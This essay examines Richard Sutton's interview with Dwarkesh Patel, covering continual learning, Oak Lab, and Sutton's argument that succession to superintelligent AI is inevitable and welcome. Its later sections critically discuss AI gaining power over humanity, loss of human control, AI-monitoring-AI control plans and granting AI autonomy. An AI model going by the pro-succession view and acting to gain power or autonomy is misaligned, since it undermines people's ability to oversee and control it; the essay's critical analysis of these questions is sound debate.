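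A network with two weights is enough to test this. It multiplies two inputs by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 2, so any weights that add up to 2 will fit, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent always arrives at (1, 1), because the example changes both weights equally. So the algorithm does select one solution among many, and Sutton overstates his case. But nothing guarantees that the solution is a good one. If only the first input matters in the real world, the right weights were (2, 0), and the network will answer 1 to the inputs (1, 0) when it should answer 2.

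The same network also shows how learning can destroy knowledge. The new example involves only *w*₁, so training on it alone to correct the mistake changes the weights to (2, 1). The network then answers 3 to the original example, which it used to get right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on both examples together leads to (2, 0), which fits both. This is why developers usually train on large mixed batches, and why learning from a stream of events, one at a time, is so difficult.

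Mowshowitz answered the complaint that models generalise poorly with "So do humans". This works against anyone who thinks a system that generalises poorly can't be intelligent, since people often fail to carry a skill from one setting to another. But it doesn't address the claim, which Sutskever made to Patel in November 2025, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in a matter of weeks, while models, according to Patel, train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.

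Mowshowitz made a better argument in 2026, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*. He attributed to Patel the view that an AI learns to do something only from checkable examples of that thing, and perhaps combines a few of them. Mowshowitz said he doesn't think even current systems work that way. If he is right, listing the skills developers have data for is a poor way to predict what a model can do.

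### Learning in the weights and in the context

Patel, like Sutton, complains that LLMs don't learn on the job. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) recounts Patel's analogy of teaching the saxophone by sending in a new child for each attempt, with written notes on how the last child failed. No child would ever learn to play this way, and an LLM that starts every session afresh with a file of notes is in much the same position.

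Opinions differ on how serious this is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Sutskever both see it as a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz was also more optimistic than Patel about many of the specific obstacles.

One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary on Sutton suggested that a whole system could learn continually even if the LLM inside it does not. For example, a coding agent might break a program on Monday by updating a library, write a note not to update that library, then read the note on Tuesday and leave the library alone. The LLM's weights haven't changed, but the agent's behaviour has changed in response to something unexpected, which is the test Sutton set when he told Patel that LLMs are never surprised.

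A model can therefore learn facts and instructions during use. It is much less clear that it can learn skills, because notes help only a reader who already knows how to use them. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, and no note could teach them to, but over two or three years they learn again by watching their feet.

Some developers already update a model's weights with data from its use. Javed counted the autocomplete model in Cursor, a coding tool, as a real case of continual learning, because the company collects data from its many users and retrains on the whole batch. He considers this inefficient, since someone who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with everybody else. Engram, a startup whose founders spoke to Sequoia Capital, wants to put a single team's knowledge into a model's weights.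 Patel has proposed letting a model fine-tune itself whenever a problem no longer fits in its context. He said the most naive approach, training on everything the model observes, reportedly doesn't work very well.

Models can do a lot without any change to their weights. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in early 2025. It has doubled every several months and is now many hours. A model has to cope with many surprises in a job that long, so learning in context evidently goes further than it did when Sutton and Patel spoke. But each task starts afresh, so the time horizon doesn't measure whether a model would do its hundredth task for the same employer better than its first, which is the improvement Patel wants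 from a new employee.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's announcement, which calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026). In the two-weight case, that means finding (2, 0) from the second example without looking at the first again.

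Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His first remedy is to have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far that weight moves at each update. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrives, so the network would keep what it had already learned. The design he presented in 2025, *The Oak Architecture*, includes these learned step sizes and has every component learn continually.

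The second remedy is continual backprop. Ordinary training gives a network random weights once, at the start, and in Sutton's account the network gradually loses the variety they provide. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and training then determines which ones are useful. Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, tested the algorithm in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They gave ordinary networks a long series of image-recognition tasks, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevented this decline, so the network kept its ability to learn new things. The experiment doesn't show a solution to the separate problem of retaining what a network has already learned.

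Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed admitted that this is impossible today, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton counts on computers becoming a hundred times more efficient. That would take ten years if efficiency doubled every 18 months, and it would bring the agent down to 20 watts only if a version could already run on 2,000 watts today.

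Javed also told Sequoia Capital that developers can do "as much pre-training as we want", and that the big disagreement is about not letting models learn afterwards. This is a much milder position than calling LLMs the wrong place to start, and Mowshowitz, who thought continual learning was well worth trying, would find little in it to object to. Sutton, sitting beside Javed, said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But Javed doesn't think anyone can add the new algorithms to an existing LLM. He would train a new foundation model from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and he thinks the big laboratories can't accept that because they have products to sell.

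## Is succession to AI inevitable, and should it be welcomed?

Sutton's forecast of succession doesn't depend on Oak Lab's success, or on LLMs running out of text. It only needs somebody, at some point, to build something much more intelligent than people. In the last twelve minutes or so of the interview, he gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
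2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any person's.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is more or less inevitable. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he had made the same four points at a conference in Shanghai two weeks earlier. The four points don't imply that succession would be good. Patel accepted all of them and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation on how worried to be.

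The phrase "augmented humans" makes the conclusion very broad. It could cover people who have merged with machines, and perhaps also a small group who run everything using obedient superintelligent tools. Someone might want one of these futures and dread the others. The writer Émile Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to replace our species reject AI successionism, because they want the successors to be transformed humans.

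The second premise is stronger than the argument needs. Developers built today's LLMs without understanding how they work inside, and might reach superintelligence the same way. The fourth premise is plausible for a large gap in intelligence, such as the one between people and chimpanzees, but much less reliable for small gaps, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Sutton told Patel that he often feels citizens have little control over nation states.

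### Could people decide not to build it?

In a brief reply, Mowshowitz says he also wants to choose futures deliberately, but sees no need to accept that AI dominance is the only option or that "humans will always be unable to coordinate".

He doesn't say which premise he rejects, but his use of "always" suggests it is the first. Sutton states that premise in the present tense, and it is hard to dispute as a description of 2025. For succession to be inevitable, though, the lack of coordination has to last until somebody builds superintelligence, and Sutton gave no reason to think it will. If people did learn to coordinate, the third premise would be doubtful too, because they could agree to stop before building superintelligence.

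It would also be enough for them to agree on one prohibition, without sharing a view of how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that agreed on very little else phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That case was easier, because industry found substitutes and no country expected refrigerants to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. Still, it shows that countries without a common purpose can sometimes agree to ban something.

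Sutton could make a better defence than the one he gave Patel. A ban has to hold indefinitely to prevent succession, because a single failure may be enough to allow it. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If the chance of collapse is 20% in the first century and halves each century after that, the ban has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. So "eventually" does not by itself make succession certain. But the risk could just as well rise, because cheaper computers and better algorithms would make a ban harder to enforce. Mowshowitz's "always" points to a gap in the argument, but Sutton's conclusion could quite possibly still be true.

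Mowshowitz (2026) later comes close to granting the fourth premise in *Being Against Handoverism*, which discusses plans to let AIs take charge of the world. He doesn't object to delegating decisions, and remarks that his own coding agent was making some as he wrote. But the alternatives to a full handover seem to him either worse or too unstable to last. The only one he knows of that isn't at least as doomed as a handover is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place".

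Mowshowitz considers an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz likes Barak's post but notes that the plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set. So if superintelligence arrives on the current path, Mowshowitz expects people to lose control quickly, much as Sutton does. His hope rests almost entirely on people not building it, and he says he would like somebody to come up with a better plan.

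### Coordination in 2026

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more and saw no other option. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo also says that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

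That feeling is reasonable if each company does better by racing whatever the others do. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if it pauses alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Suppose a law then fines any company that races 2. Racing alone falls to 2 and racing together to −1, so each company does better by pausing. The companies don't have to share a philosophy or trust each other, but someone has to enforce the fine. A national government can do that at home, but there is no such enforcer between countries, and this is where Sutton's first premise is strongest.

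In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

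The leaders of several AI companies have also publicly supported slowing down. In the same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published another essay on pacing development, with a five-part proposal for legislation.

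None of this settles much. A bill that hasn't passed and a lawsuit over rivals agreeing to slow down both fit Sutton's premise. But Congress can change antitrust law, and the heads of competing companies probably wouldn't call for coordination in public if it were hopeless. International coordination is harder, because an American ban would not bind a laboratory in China.

Sutton also opposes some kinds of coordination on principle. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, Sutton (2026) said people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation instead. He had said in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it. He therefore thinks that humanity lacks a common authority and is better off without one. A treaty among independent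 states might count as decentralised cooperation, though presumably not the kind he has in mind.

### Why Sutton welcomes succession

Sutton encouraged Patel's listeners to think positively about succession, starting with what it would mean for science. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. It probably would be, but people could take pride in the discovery without wanting to hand over power to the machine.

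His grander reason is an argument from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. AIs are designed, so their makers understand them and can change them in new ways and at different speeds. Later, AIs will design other AIs.

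This contrast fits Sutton's own research programme badly. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a digital intelligence could learn about the world once and then be copied as a starting point for the next one, which would be "a huge savings". Such AIs would be replicators too. An agent that learns from its own experience also ends up with knowledge that no designer put there, which is the point of the bitter lesson. Its designers might understand the learning algorithm perfectly and still have little idea what the agent had come to believe. Sutton complained to Patel that LLMs are "so uncontrolled, so unknown", which by his own test makes them look more like replicated beings than designed ones.

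A new stage of the universe could be a bad one, even if the transition is as momentous as Sutton thinks. He partly addresses this by saying that people can choose whether to celebrate AIs as their offspring or be horrified that AIs "are not us". He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about should be a choice at all. But the choice he describes is only about attitude and doesn't include whether succession happens.

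Sutton's enthusiasm predates the interview. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that at a 2023 event in Toronto, Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI. When he presented the Oak architecture, he called AI "an unalloyed good", in a passage that the forum user anaguma quotes in *anaguma's shortform*. He was more careful with Patel, telling him that succession could turn out well or badly. But in the abstract for UCLA he again urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", the phrase he had used in Shanghai. The months of criticism after the interview don't seem to have changed his view on this subject.

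It is less clear whether Sutton would accept human extinction. Torres quotes a Vox definition of AI successionists as people who would hand the world to AI "even if that means we go extinct". One commenter in anaguma's thread thinks Sutton holds that view, and points out that he approvingly quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's line that machines "could displace us from existence". This is the commenter's inference, and Sutton did not tell Patel that extinction would be acceptable.

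In 2026, Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak Lab. Sutton answered "I don't think that's true at all" and said the world would become more exciting for them. He had talked to his hosts about investing that day, and few founders in that position would have said that humans would become irrelevant.

### Patel's objections

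Patel compared AI successors with future generations of humans, who may also be more capable than we are. Sutton wondered whether *Homo sapiens* might give rise to a new group as the Neanderthals had given rise to *Homo sapiens*. This is a poor example because the Neanderthals were a separate branch of the human family. They disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory and displaced them, though a little of their DNA survives in people today.

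Patel doubted that kinship was much comfort in any case. The Nazis were human, he said, and we would be quite concerned about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence anyway, for example over who controls the atom bombs. That may be true, but people with no say over nuclear weapons still have good reason to care whether they are used.

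Sutton also said that people's openness to change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks they are "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is far from perfect. Patel answered with the example of Russia under the tsar. Someone who rightly wanted change there in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind before supporting it, since both the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were changes. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want something better, but it isn't evidence that a particular successor would be better.

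Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled, as if "we are here first" and should always have things our way. He advised working towards local goals, such as those of one's family. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the whole future should go, because people will disagree and come into conflict.

This has some merit, but wanting to keep some control is far more modest than wanting to dictate the future of the universe. If imposing a future on everyone is aggressive, building superintelligence without their agreement looks at least as aggressive as trying to prevent it. The advice also means that Mowshowitz and Sutton agree on less than Mowshowitz suggested. He credited Sutton with wanting people to choose carefully which future to steer towards, but in the transcript Sutton is rather wary of steering.

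Patel's last comparison was with raising children. Good parents don't decide that a son will be president, but they try to give him sound values in case he ends up with power. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, and that this might be a reasonable target for AI too. Sutton largely agreed, but expected the children to come up with values their parents find strange.

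A few minutes earlier, he had taken a similar danger to digital minds more seriously. He said that an AI that absorbs what its copies have learned elsewhere could take in viruses or "hidden goals" and be destroyed by them, and he wanted to know how it could protect itself. Humanity could also ask how to protect itself before it hands power to minds it doesn't fully understand.

Sutton then added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if the most intelligent things gain power whatever anyone else wants, succession will happen even to people who don't consent to it. Their consent would matter only if they could refuse together, and Sutton's argument starts from the premise that they can't.
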